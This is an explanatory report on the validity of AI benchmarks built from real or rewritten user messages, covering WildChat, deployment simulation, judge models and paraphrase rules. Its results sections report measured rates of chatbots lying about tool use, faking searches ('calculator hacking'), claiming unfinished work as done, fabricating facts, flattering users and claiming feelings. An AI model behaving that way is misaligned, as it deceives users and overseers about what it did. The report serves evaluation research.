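# Rewriting real user messages for AI benchmarks, and what it does to the validity of the results

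## How a user's message becomes a test item, and what validity means

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of inputs and a rule for scoring the system's replies. For chatbots like ChatGPT, which run on large language models, the inputs are texts such as exam questions, invented scenarios, or messages that real people once sent to a chatbot. Evaluators use real messages to learn how a system behaves in ordinary use, for instance how often it flatters people or claims to have a personal life. Some evaluators change the messages before testing. They reword a message so that a model will not recognize it from its training data, remove details that could identify the author, or rewrite it so that the behavior under study occurs more often. Validity here means that the altered messages still measure how the system behaves with real users, and it depends on what the evaluator changed and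 what the evaluator wants to conclude.

In this report, an original message is one that a real user typed to an AI system, unchanged except for the routine removal of identifiers. A rewrite is any altered version of an original message that is used as a test item, and the rewriter is the person or language model that produces it. Traffic is all the messages that a deployed system receives in a stated period.

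### Where the messages come from

The companies that run chatbots have the best record of user conversations. As Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, those conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot see them. They instead use public chat logs, especially one called WildChat.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstration programs. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it. The release they describe runs from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations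 from 204,736 IP addresses, a rough count of users. A little over half of the exchanges are in English, and about 41% of the conversations go beyond a single exchange.

Before publication, the team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links from the text, and converted IP addresses into coded strings. The messages are otherwise unchanged. One user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without stating what they wanted. Zhao and colleagues note that real requests often need a second exchange for this reason.

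WildChat has since grown, with a later release running to the end of July 2025. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew on WildChat for *Eudaimonia*, a benchmark of chatbots' social behavior. They counted about 3.2 million conversations in the openly available version, with 1.44 million in English after removing duplicates. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes another log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is similar in size to the first WildChat release but has less information about who wrote what. Its conversations come from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models.

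A log of real messages reflects the particular people who used the service. Zhao and colleagues warn that a chatbot on Hugging Face mostly attracts people connected to the IT world, that links on Reddit brought in certain communities, and that anonymity may have drawn users who wanted to write things they would not write elsewhere. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured the skew by comparing WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat users as a whole most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. The later part of WildChat also contains many near-identical templated prompts of the kind a program sends, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before September 2024.

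### From message to verdict

To turn such a log into a test, an evaluator picks some messages, alters them or leaves them unchanged, sends each one to the model under test and collects the reply. A judge then decides whether the reply shows the behavior. The judge can be a person, but with tens of thousands of replies to read, it is usually another language model. It receives a written definition of the behavior, the message and the reply, and returns a yes or a no.

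Judge models make mistakes, so evaluators check them against people. Huang and colleagues had six annotators label 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. The judge model agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%). A second study by the same team found weaker agreement on some behaviors, including flattery.

### Four ways to alter a message

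Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a chatbot claims to have feelings about the user. The table shows an invented message and four rewrites of it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original message | my sister moved to leeds last month for a nursing job and now i mostly just talk to u at night lol. is that weird |
| Paraphrase | Ever since my sister left for her nursing job in Leeds a month ago, you're mainly who I talk to at night. Is that odd? |
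| Anonymization | my sister moved to another city recently for work and now i mostly just talk to u at night lol. is that weird |
| Perturbation (spelling) | my sistr movd to leeds last mnth for a nursing job and now i mostly just talk to u at nite lol. is that wierd |
| Targeted rewrite | my sister moved to leeds last month for a nursing job and now i mostly just talk to u at night lol. do u look forward to it too |

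A paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning and change only the words. Here, the paraphrase drops the "lol" and tidies the spelling, which moves the register (the style of language suited to a situation) from a late-night text towards an email. The evaluator meant to ask the same thing again, so any difference in the model's behavior counts as an error.

Anonymization protects the author's privacy by making them harder to identify. The rewriter can delete details, generalize them, as in the table, or replace each one with a consistent invented detail, which is called pseudonymization. For example, the sister would move to Hull for a teaching job, and would still live in Hull if she came up again later. Anonymization can also change the model's behavior, an unintended side effect that the evaluator may never look for.

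A perturbation is an experiment in which the evaluator deliberately changes one feature of a message, such as spelling, politeness or emotional intensity, and keeps the rest the same. The finding is the difference in the model's behavior between the two versions.

A targeted rewrite makes a chosen behavior more likely while keeping the topic and tone. The last row of the table keeps the sister, the move and the "lol", but now invites the chatbot to say that it looks forward to the nightly talks. Because the evaluator writes such messages to make the behavior more frequent, its frequency in the test cannot be used to estimate its frequency among real users.

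In practice, a single rewrite can combine several of the changes that the table lists separately. A language model asked only to paraphrase a message may also correct the spelling, drop a place name and soften the tone.

### Validity belongs to a conclusion

Designers of exams and psychological tests have argued about validity for a century. Their common reference is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). The *Standards* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use, and Shepard (2016) treats this definition as settled. Shepard stresses that interpretation and use form a single idea, so researchers studying validity have to ask whether a test is adequate for a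 specific purpose. No test is valid in general; a mathematics exam, for example, can be good evidence about which students are ready for an advanced course but poor evidence about which teachers deserve promotion.

A test can fail to support a conclusion because it leaves out part of what it should cover, or because its scores depend on something unrelated to the subject, such as how hard a mathematics exam is to read. A benchmark made from user messages can have both faults. The selected messages may miss most of what people ask, and the rewriter's style may affect the model's replies.

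*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread gaps in construct validity, meaning the support for the claim that a test measures the concept in its name. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models similarly. For safety subjects, the agreement was often weak. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject, which suggests that format can affect rankings and that wording might too.

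*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general mistake as using observations gathered for one purpose to support a different claim. The numbers can be accurate and still not support the comparison someone draws from them. For a benchmark made from user messages, three claims need separate support.

The most demanding claim is about the traffic rate, which is the share of replies on real traffic that show the behavior. An example is that 2% of a chatbot's replies to real users claim feelings. A benchmark supports such a claim only if its own percentage comes close to the traffic rate. A claim about change is that the behavior is more or less common in one model than in another, typically in a new version than in its predecessor. A ranking puts many models in order. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues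 (2026) grade their forecasts separately on whether they got the direction of change right and, as a harder test, on how close they came to the actual rate. Sheahan and Carroll, who find WildChat a loose but useful stand-in for current traffic, also check rates and rankings separately.

A benchmark's ranking of models can hold up under a change of judge even when its scores do not. Huang and colleagues scored the same replies again with judge models from two other companies. GPT-5.4 was stricter than their main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on all 29 model settings they compared, by between 2.1 and 12.8 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Anyone who quotes a rate from that benchmark therefore has to name the judge, though this matters less for the ranking.

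### Two sources of error

The distance between a benchmark score and the traffic rate splits into two parts. Let *f(x)* be the chance that a model's reply to message *x* shows the behavior. It is a chance because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Let *T(x)* be the rewrite of *x*. Then:

benchmark score − traffic rate =
[mean *f(T(x))* − mean *f(x)*, both over the selected messages]
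\+ [mean *f(x)* over the selected messages − mean *f(x)* over traffic]

The first bracket is the rewriting effect, the error from changing the chosen messages. The second is the selection effect, the error from which messages the evaluator chose. The equation always holds because the mean of *f(x)* over the selected messages is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels.

When an evaluator wants to estimate how often a chatbot behaves a certain way in real traffic, selecting the messages can cause more error than rewriting them. Suppose a chatbot claims to have feelings in 2% of its replies in real traffic. An evaluator selects messages from lonely or affectionate users, and the rate on those original messages is 30%. Rewriting the messages raises it to 36%. The benchmark score is then 34 percentage points above the traffic rate, with 28 points due to selection and 6 due to rewriting.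 Selection multiplied the rate by 15, and rewriting multiplied it by a further 1.2.

The two effects can also have opposite signs. If selection adds 5 points and rewriting subtracts 5, the score matches the traffic rate by luck, and there is no reason to expect a match for the next model. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's behavior by having it answer conversations from an earlier model's deployment. They split their forecast error into two parts by changing one thing at a time. To measure the error from their test environment, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with its rate in live use. To measure the error from using older conversations, they kept the model and the environment the same and changed only which deployment the conversations came from. The two errors sometimes had opposite signs and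 partly canceled. The formula also assumes that the judge and the technical settings are the same in the benchmark and on traffic. If they differ, the difference adds a third term, similar to the environment error in that study.

A comparison of models depends on how much the total error differs from one model to the next. Suppose the model above, at 2% on traffic and 36% on the benchmark, has a successor at 1% and 29%. Both benchmark figures are useless as estimates of the true rate. They correctly show an improvement, but of only about a fifth, when the true rate fell by half. Suppose a third model, at 1.5% on traffic, responds strongly to the rewriter's phrasing and scores 39%. Its true rate is between those of the other two, but it ranks worst on the benchmark. A large error shared equally by all the models leaves their ranking unchanged, while a much smaller error can change the ranking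 if it affects only some of them.

### Why the test has to be paired

To measure the effect of rewriting, an evaluator has to run the same model on each selected message and on its rewrite, then average the differences. Comparing originals with rewrites of other messages does not isolate this effect, because the two groups may have differed before the rewriting.

If the rewrites in the invented example had come from a different, milder set of messages, on which the model claimed feelings only 12% of the time, the real effect of rewriting would be 36 − 12 = 24 percentage points. Comparing the rewrites (36%) with the selected originals (30%) would still give only 6 points. The same problem arises in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, where the 322 original messages and 647 rewrites come from different source messages, so the gap between the two groups mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect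 of selection.

Chance can still affect the results when messages are compared in pairs. If an evaluator runs 100 pairs with one reply to each message, the verdict might go from no to yes in 12 pairs and from yes to no in 6. The net effect is 6 points, but even if rewriting did nothing, the two counts would typically differ by about 4, so a gap of 6 is weak evidence. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the gap is 60, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Some verdicts would change even if the evaluator sent the identical message twice, so running the originals a second time gives a useful baseline.

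An outside evaluator can do all of this with a public log, a judge and access to the model. The selection effect is harder to measure because it requires the traffic rate, which usually only the company knows. The evaluator can substitute WildChat for that traffic, but then the selection effect includes both the evaluator's choice of messages from WildChat and whatever led those people to use a free chatbot on Hugging Face.

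Evaluators who work from real messages disagree mainly about the first bracket, the rewriting effect. Some would test only on the original messages, so that *T(x)* is *x* and the effect is zero. Others accept rewriting because certain behaviors are too rare in real messages to study without it, and they rely on controls that keep each rewrite close to its source. On the strictest view, a rewrite is a new question, and results on it support no conclusion about real users until someone has validated it for that conclusion.

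## The case for testing on the original messages

Testing on original messages avoids the rewriting effect. If the evaluator also picks the messages at random from recent traffic, the only selection effect left is the difference between recent and future traffic. The share of test replies that show a behavior then directly estimates the traffic rate.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this reasoning to build a method they call deployment simulation. Their study is the strongest support for leaving users' wording unchanged, because they checked their forecasts against what the models did after release.

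### How deployment simulation works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace the model behind ChatGPT, and people are still talking to the old one. The method has five steps.

1. The team picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, so every eligible message has the same chance of selection. It keeps each message and everything before it, and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
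2. The new model writes the next reply, in a technical setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team fixes the judge's instructions, and a judge model labels every reply for every listed behavior. The resulting percentages are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two sets of rates.

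The new model would receive the invented message about the sister in Leeds with its lower case and its "lol" intact, along with any earlier exchanges. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method leaves out how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated further exchanges in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern misleading the user, for instance by inventing the result of a web search. For these nine, the judge could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

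Even this sample of ChatGPT's traffic excludes users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, business accounts, Temporary Chats and every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore provide little information about, for example, people who upload a medical letter and ask what it means. Software also removed identifying details from the messages before the new model received them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with that model, this removal may have led the judge to report fabricated facts where there were none.

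### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and live rates for 20 behaviors in each of three releases, for a total of 60 pairs. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is less impressive than it looks, because some of the behaviors are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will get a high correlation. Forecasts that were exactly double the live rate for every behavior would still have a correlation of 1.

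The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The most careful test was on GPT-5.4. The team finalized the forecasts after the model's release, because they had improved the test software in the meantime, but before they looked at its live results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviors.

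| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.2 (the previous model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was nearly exact. For the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate. The simulation beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average accuracy was not significantly better (p = 0.66).

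Williams and colleagues explain this partly by noting that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that a constant bias in their test software spoiled the forecasts for those categories. The simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The researchers argue that large changes matter most for a release decision, which is fair, but nobody knows before the release which behaviors will change. The no-change forecast's wins don't support rewriting, because that forecast also uses unaltered messages.

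The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The live rate was 21 times the forecast, mostly because the test software did not reproduce the live product closely enough. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the messages came from conversations with an older model. Original wording is therefore not enough for an accurate forecast, but it did not cause the large errors in this study.

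OpenAI has since worked on the software, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the median error from the test environment is down to a factor of 1.2. To forecast whether a behavior will become more or less common, the company compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias they share cancels out. However, the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against live rates. Those forecasts therefore lack the check after release that makes the method more credible than an ordinary benchmark.

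Apart from accuracy, another argument for original messages is that they can reveal behaviors evaluators haven't thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. An evaluator who rewrites messages to bring out a behavior has to think of it first, and few people would have thought of calculator hacking. This is only one case, though, and the behavior was fairly common.

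### Real messages chosen for their difficulty

OpenAI already had a benchmark, Challenging Prompts, made of real ChatGPT user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Because the wording is real, the benchmark's weaknesses cannot come from rewriting. It therefore gives an idea of how much selecting messages this way weakens a benchmark by itself.

Failure rates on the difficult prompts are far higher than in live use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed harassment in 21% of its replies to the difficult prompts and in 0.063% of its live replies, a ratio of more than 300. The ratio is approximate because the judging and technical setup differed, but no plausible difference in setup would explain most of the gap. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

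The difficult prompts were worse than deployment simulation at showing whether a behavior was becoming more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested both methods on the benchmark's nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

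The gap of 92% to 54% rests on only 13 cases, and one category accounts for much of it. On extremism, none of the models failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts wrongly predicted no change all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, and a difference of two cases could easily be luck. The extremism result does show a real weakness of the difficult prompts, but the weakness is that prompts that no longer produce any failures can't detect a change, not that they predict a change in the wrong direction.

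The difficult prompts sometimes showed the wrong direction of change between models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the benchmark but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in live use. This is probably because the benchmark consists of messages that older models handled badly. A new model can do worse on those and better on the far larger number of ordinary messages, or the reverse. The effect of selecting difficult messages then differs between models, so it does not cancel out when they are compared.

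Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the difficult-prompt scores into traffic rates. For each category, they fitted a curve to the scores and live rates of three earlier models and used it to estimate the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation's forecast was closer to the live rate than this estimate in 6 of 9 categories. On non-violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 made no errors on the difficult prompts, so the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000. The live rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0. The simulation's overall advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the team had corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the results, so they do not count it as confirmation.

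These comparisons support random sampling more directly than they support original wording, because both sets of messages were real and the randomly chosen set did better. Williams and colleagues did not run a rewritten version of their random sample, so their study does not show how much accuracy a careful paraphrase would have lost. It does show that a benchmark made entirely of authentic messages can still be a poor guide to traffic.

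OpenAI still uses the difficult prompts, including in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They help test how a model handles hard cases, which is different from measuring how often it misbehaves.

### Public logs as a substitute

Almost nobody else can use this method, because it requires a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested a public alternative by replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and comparing the rates of 19 behaviors with the rates in live use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about 3 on average.

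Their blog post and the paper by Williams and colleagues report the same line of work, with slightly different averages because the blog post includes more models. The paper covers only three models and gives an average error of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent private traffic. By either account, an outsider with a free public log can tell whether a behavior occurs in roughly 1 in 1,000 replies or 1 in 100,000. Occasional estimates miss by much more. In the blog post's wider comparison, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the live rate.

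Comparing models is harder. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behavior in live use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked their five models separately for each behavior, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and live use was 0.57. A correlation of that size is useful if there is nothing better, but many of the individual orderings would be wrong.

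WildChat's errors were largest for behaviors connected with agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six behaviors in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, and report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. The six make up most of the misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging. The 37 probably reflects a few extreme errors more than a typical one.

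The weakness is unsurprising, since WildChat's users had little opportunity to ask for such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain only one or two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. The log was also two to three years old at the time of the test.

Outsiders usually cannot read the chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the judge, the average WildChat error on the misalignment behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Every conversation in WildChat was with an OpenAI model, so it may represent other companies' traffic less well.

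All these results come from the older WildChat release, which ends in May 2024, and they may not hold for the larger one. Hicke and Tomlinson searched the larger release for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings that at least 100 conversations share word for word. They found 774, and 39% of the conversations in the dataset use one. The most common, an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a gaming chat group, occurs about 200,000 times. Most of the templated conversations date from after September 2024.

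If an evaluator sampled uniformly from the larger release, about 40% of the test would therefore be text that programs sent in bulk. The test average would not represent anyone's ordinary use of a chatbot, even though every item would be an original message. Removing the templated conversations helps, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that the later months still had implausibly many users and conversations.

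Even the earlier, cleaner part of the WildChat log has relatively few simple factual questions. Over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, such questions fell from 62% to 49% of tasks on Bing Copilot and from 32% to 17% in WildChat. A behavior that mostly occurs when people look up facts would therefore seem rarer in WildChat than it is on a service like Copilot, even if no one changed any of the messages.

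One result suggests that original messages are less necessary, at least for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages, and had a judge check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in entirely invented conversations. The two rankings of those eleven were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

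Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why the rankings agree. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs behavior in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults such as making things up. Either way, invented conversations ranked these models in nearly the same order as real ones did. The models came from different companies and generations, so the differences between them were probably large, and the agreement may not hold for two successive versions of one model.

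### Agents and rare harms

Testing an agent realistically takes more than the user's original message. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and reacts to the results, and an evaluator cannot let an unreleased model do this on live systems. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and used another language model and a reconstructed workspace to generate the tools' responses. A judge shown the original and simulated versions side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

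In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers use the agent differently. Even when the evaluator preserves the original wording, a random sample represents only the population it came from.

Rare harms are the most serious difficulty for testing on original messages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior, an evaluator needs roughly three divided by the behavior's rate in conversations. A behavior that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies requires about 100,000 conversations, which is the size of the WildChat test. One that occurs once in 10 million replies requires about 30 million, and a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. In its announcement, OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments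 at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest keeping the original wording, deliberately sampling more of the messages that seem likely to cause trouble, and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1% of traffic as emotionally intense, and half the test messages come from that 1%. If the behavior appears in 2% of the replies to marked messages and 0.01% of the replies to the others, weighting each rate by its group's share of traffic gives an estimated overall rate of 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.03%. The difficult prompts can't be corrected this way because nobody recorded what share of traffic they represent.

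The remedy depends on a filter that marks the right messages, and it cannot cover requests that people will only start making once a more capable model exists. It also needs a large supply of conversations, which a company that receives millions of new ones every day has. An outside evaluator has to work from a fixed public log, and for some behaviors that log may contain only a handful of messages that would elicit them.

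## The case for controlled rewriting

Evaluators who rewrite messages usually do so because they can't find enough suitable originals. Huang and colleagues searched 1,442,077 English opening messages in WildChat for ones that had led ChatGPT into harmful social behavior during casual conversation. They found 322, or about one in 4,500. They found no examples of one of the ten behaviors on their list, in which a chatbot suggests a new communication channel that the user did not ask for.

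The figure of one in 4,500 gives an idea of how few usable originals an outside evaluator can expect from a large public log. It is not an estimate of how often such messages occur in traffic, because the search skipped role-play and practical tasks, dropped near-duplicates and relied at first on a small model that probably missed some cases.

A small test set gives imprecise results. Huang and colleagues count their results in checks, each of which pairs one message with one behavior that the message can provoke. The 322 originals yield 960 checks, or about 107 for each of the nine remaining behaviors. With 107 checks, a violation rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Adding 647 rewrites raises the total to 3,147 checks, or about 350 per behavior, and cuts the margin to about 5 points. This margin covers only chance. If rewriting shifts the violation rate, adding more rewrites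 gives a more precise estimate of the shifted rate.

When real messages run out, the usual alternative is to invent test messages. Many benchmarks of social behavior use invented scenarios, which Huang and colleagues argue may lack the complexity of real conversations. A rewrite at least starts from a message that a real person sent to a chatbot.

Privacy is another reason to rewrite. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and a company that holds such messages can't simply publish them as a benchmark. With rewrites, outsiders could inspect the test items without reading the users' original messages.

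Finally, a model may have already trained on a published message that it is tested on. WildChat is a public dataset, so a newer model may also have trained on ChatGPT's answer to the message. In later experiments, rewording mostly failed to solve this problem, although evaluators had hoped it would.

### From 1.44 million messages to 647 rewrites

Huang and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether chatbots follow a set of principles called the Social AI Design Code. They wrote the code after listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and discussions with safety staff at several AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should not pass itself off as human, manufacture intimacy or prolong a conversation beyond what the user needs. They test for behaviors such as claiming emotions, inventing a personal life, flattering the user and failing to tell someone who treats the chatbot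 as a person that it is an AI. A user who asks for role-play can override most of these rules. The researchers do not claim that a single bad reply harms anyone.

The team searched for originals with a cheap model first and more expensive ones later. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked every opening message and kept the 560,969 it classified as casual conversation. It then checked each message and ChatGPT's reply for a violation, once for every behavior. GPT-4o-mini and then Claude Opus 4.6 repeated both checks on the remaining messages, which reduced the pool to 1,047. The team removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 368, then read those by hand and kept 322.

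ChatGPT had trouble with all of these messages, but another model might fail on them differently. The team therefore had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 answer each message, and added a check for every behavior that any of the three showed.

GPT-4o-mini checked whether the user was chatting casually (the topic filter) and whether the reply broke a rule (the violation filter). The rewrites come from near-misses, which are messages that met only one of these criteria. Each near-miss went through the following steps.

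1. One of three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6), chosen at random, rewrites the message. It receives a definition of the target behavior, three originals that triggered the behavior and three other near-misses. Its instructions are to keep the general topic and the register, and to make the behavior more likely without being obvious about it.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4, again chosen at random, replies to the rewrite. If Claude Opus 4.6 finds no violation in the reply, the team discards the rewrite. This rule removed 23,796 candidates.
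3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the rewrite alongside three originals that triggered the behavior, and picks the message least likely to come from a human. If it picks the rewrite, the team discards it. This removed another 3,357.
4. The team drops near-duplicates, along with any rewrite whose embedding similarity to its source is below 0.75. That left 684.
5. The team reads the remaining rewrites. It accepted 647.

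The violation and naturalness checks alone rejected about 42 candidates for each rewrite in the benchmark. The process aims for text like the targeted rewrite of the Leeds message in the first section, which ends with a new question.

The rewriter's instructions oddly present the near-misses as negative examples, describing them as too unnatural or off-topic to trigger the behavior, even though real users typed them. The rewriter therefore gets a few hundred provocative originals as models of natural writing, and more ordinary messages as examples of what to avoid.

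### What embedding similarity can detect

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists *a* and *b* by the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths together. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. If embeddings had only two numbers, two texts with embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

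The score has no natural cut-off between "same meaning" and "different meaning", so the evaluator has to choose one. Huang and colleagues count two messages as near-duplicates at 0.85. In a separate experiment with close paraphrases, they require 0.90 and have people confirm that the meaning is unchanged. For the rewrites they require only 0.75, so a rewrite can pass even if it is too different from its source to count as a near-duplicate. The lower threshold is reasonable for a targeted rewrite, which has to change something, but it means the rule checks only that the topic is the same, not the meaning.

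Even texts with high embedding similarity may not involve the same task. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a model's training data for texts that match benchmark problems, and had a language model judge whether the closest matches involved the same task. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, between 15% and 40% did not. They used a different embedding model and mostly programming problems, so the percentages don't carry over to chat messages, but the weakness probably does. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, also found that embedding similarity could not reliably distinguish a reworded history exam question from other questions on the same subject.

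The differences that matter most in a conversation can be very small in the text. "i think he lied to me" and "he lied to me" share a topic and nearly all their words, but a chatbot should treat a suspicion differently from a settled fact. Adding "not" can reverse a message's meaning without changing its embedding much. In the example from Leeds, the sister, the job and the nightly talks would keep the similarity score high, even though the new last question determines whether the user is inviting the chatbot to claim feelings.

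The rule also compares each rewrite only with its own near-miss, so it doesn't ensure that the rewrites as a group resemble the originals, and the two groups differ. Casual small talk makes up 47.8% of the originals, while personal development (goals, habits, motivation) makes up 45.7% of the rewrites.

### Stricter rules for a paraphrase

Rules can specify a rewrite much more tightly than topic and register do. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) wrote such rules for recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, which they wanted to replay with new agents. A user's complaint about a premature code change, for example, makes no sense if the new agent never made that change, so they built a simulator that writes what the user would probably have said instead.

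They rewrote sessions to test this simulator. If it had truly captured what a user wanted, it should still respond like that user when the session has the same content in a different form. A simulator that leaned on the exact wording would do worse. They had GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase every message from both the user and the agent, under these rules:

- Every fact, figure, file name, command and error message stays the same.
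- A question stays a question, an instruction stays an instruction and a report stays a report.
- The speaker remains exactly as sure and as specific as before.
- Every negating word stays as it was.
- The paraphrase adds no "still", "already" or "again", and removes none, because these words make claims about the history of the problem.
- The user's own messages keep their spelling mistakes, length, bluntness or politeness, lower case and missing punctuation. Someone who typed four words gets back four or five.

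Embedding similarity can miss violations of nearly every rule. The paraphrase of the Leeds message in the first section would break the last rule, because it dropped the "lol" and tidied the spelling. A targeted rewrite could not follow all these rules, because it works by changing what the user says or asks.

Kim and colleagues also merged consecutive user messages into one 153 times. They then had a judge model rate how closely each simulated reply matched the real user's reply, from 0 to 100. For single replies, their simulator scored 53.2 on the original sessions and 49.5 on the rewritten ones. The content score fell by 2.3 points and the style score by 5.2. A rival simulator, which works from a script of the user's recorded messages, showed a similar pattern. Scores barely changed for two simulators that relied less on the recording and were much less accurate to begin with.

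The larger drop in style could have occurred because the paraphrases lost some of each person's way of writing, which the rules forbade, or because the merged messages are longer than what people sent. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. A model may not follow the rules in its prompt, so an evaluator has to read the output to check.

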